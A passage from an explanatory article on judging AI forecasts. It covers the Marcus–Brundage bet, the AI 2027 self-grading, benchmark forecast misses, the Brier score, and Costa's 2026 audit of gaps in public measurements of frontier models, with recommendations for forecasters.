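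The bet has more than a year to run. Three of the ten tasks require AI to produce prize-level books, screenplays and scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement. Brundage wins only if AI completes at least eight tasks, so it must complete at least one of these three.

Recent results show how much depends on the wording. One task is to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Claude has done this for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is much harder than most, but one success does not show that it can convert arbitrary proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is surely important enough to count as a prize-level discovery, but Alpöge guided Claude to a central idea, so Marcus could argue that a human was too involved. Even then, the two sides would be arguing about a phrase both accepted in 2024, which is a smaller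 dispute than whether AI has hit a wall.

*AI 2027* made more predictions, with dates and numbers. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, graded the predictions for 2025. It found that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, so a predicted year of progress took about 18 months, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. The group was grading its own work, and it is easier to be generous with a qualitative prediction than with a number.

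Even a forecast that clearly missed can be hard to interpret. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best score that August was 74.9%. But OpenAI later found faulty tasks in the test, which account for part of the shortfall and might have kept even a perfect programmer below 85%.

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute made the opposite mistake. They forecast that the best score in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, would be 14%, but it reached 33%. The institute cautioned that this comparison depends on the problem sets, and the benchmark's makers keep adding new problems. If the problems behind the 33% were easier than those the experts had in mind, the forecast was less wrong than it seems. Still, the choice of problems probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the actual score was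 more than twice the forecast.

These two records don't show that optimists or pessimists are generally right, since they cover different measures and only a short period. Judging a forecaster requires many predictions and a scoring method that gives people the best score on average when they state what they really believe. One such method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. A single bet isn't enough to judge a forecaster, because someone who is right to be 91% confident will still lose about one time in eleven.

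Small predictions are the most practical for a launch. Before the next release, anyone can pick a few tasks they understand well enough to judge and state how likely AI is to manage them, as Anson Ho did at Epoch.

### How much of the public record can support such tests

Forecasts about AI progress in general need consistent measurements over several years, and fewer of these exist than the number of published scores suggests. Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the public data could not support the analysis he had planned. He instead published *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, an audit of the data with a cutoff date of 12 August 2026.

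Costa wanted to relate a model's time horizon to the computation its developer had used to train it. This would help to show whether a jump came from better methods or simply from more computation, as one writer suggested about Claude Mythos Preview. But of the 62 systems in the audit, only seven had both figures:

| | Systems | With an estimate of training computation | With a METR time horizon |
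|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 27 | 8 | 26 |
| Open-weight models, which anyone can download | 35 | 35 | 0 |

None of the closed models from 2026 in the sample had an estimate of training compute. The missing estimates are therefore concentrated among the models people argue about most, and a researcher can't assume those models resemble the others.

Changes to the tests can also distort comparisons. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both the old and new versions of its task set, and found larger gaps between models on the new version. A horizon four times as long as another model's on the old tasks would typically be about 5.3 times as long on the new ones. Someone who combined old measurements of early models with new measurements of recent ones could mistake part of this difference for faster progress. With only seven models, the true ratio on the new tasks could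 be anywhere from about 4.1 to 6.9. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 models.

The measurements also come from very few sources. METR produced 52 of the 71 results that Costa counted as substantive, or 73%. All 52 rely on the same tasks and methods, so an error in the tasks could affect every one of them. Costa calculates that the record is less diverse than it would be if two sources had each produced half of it.

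METR dominates the data partly because Costa selected systems and results for an analysis based on METR's horizons. The scores behind the ECI are a much broader record, but they don't supply the missing computation figures. The audit is a preprint with Costa as its only author, and he describes his sample as selected rather than complete.

Costa's recommendations don't depend on the exact percentages. Forecasters should state what they are predicting, which version of the benchmark will decide the result, and how that version relates to earlier ones. They should name the model, harness, tools, judge and computing budget, and say which data are missing and which sources depend on each other. They should also fix the method in advance and test it on later results. As an example of good practice, Costa cites a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, which reported overall capability,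 held-out tasks, fixed token budgets and cost together.

Some of the gaps would be easy to close without help from the large AI companies. All 35 open-weight models in the audit already have an estimate of training computation, so if METR measured the time horizons of ten of them, the number of systems with both figures would rise from 7 to 17. Costa also recommends retesting a fixed group of open-weight models whenever a benchmark changes. The models stay the same, so if the harness and settings do too, any lasting change in scores must come from the test.
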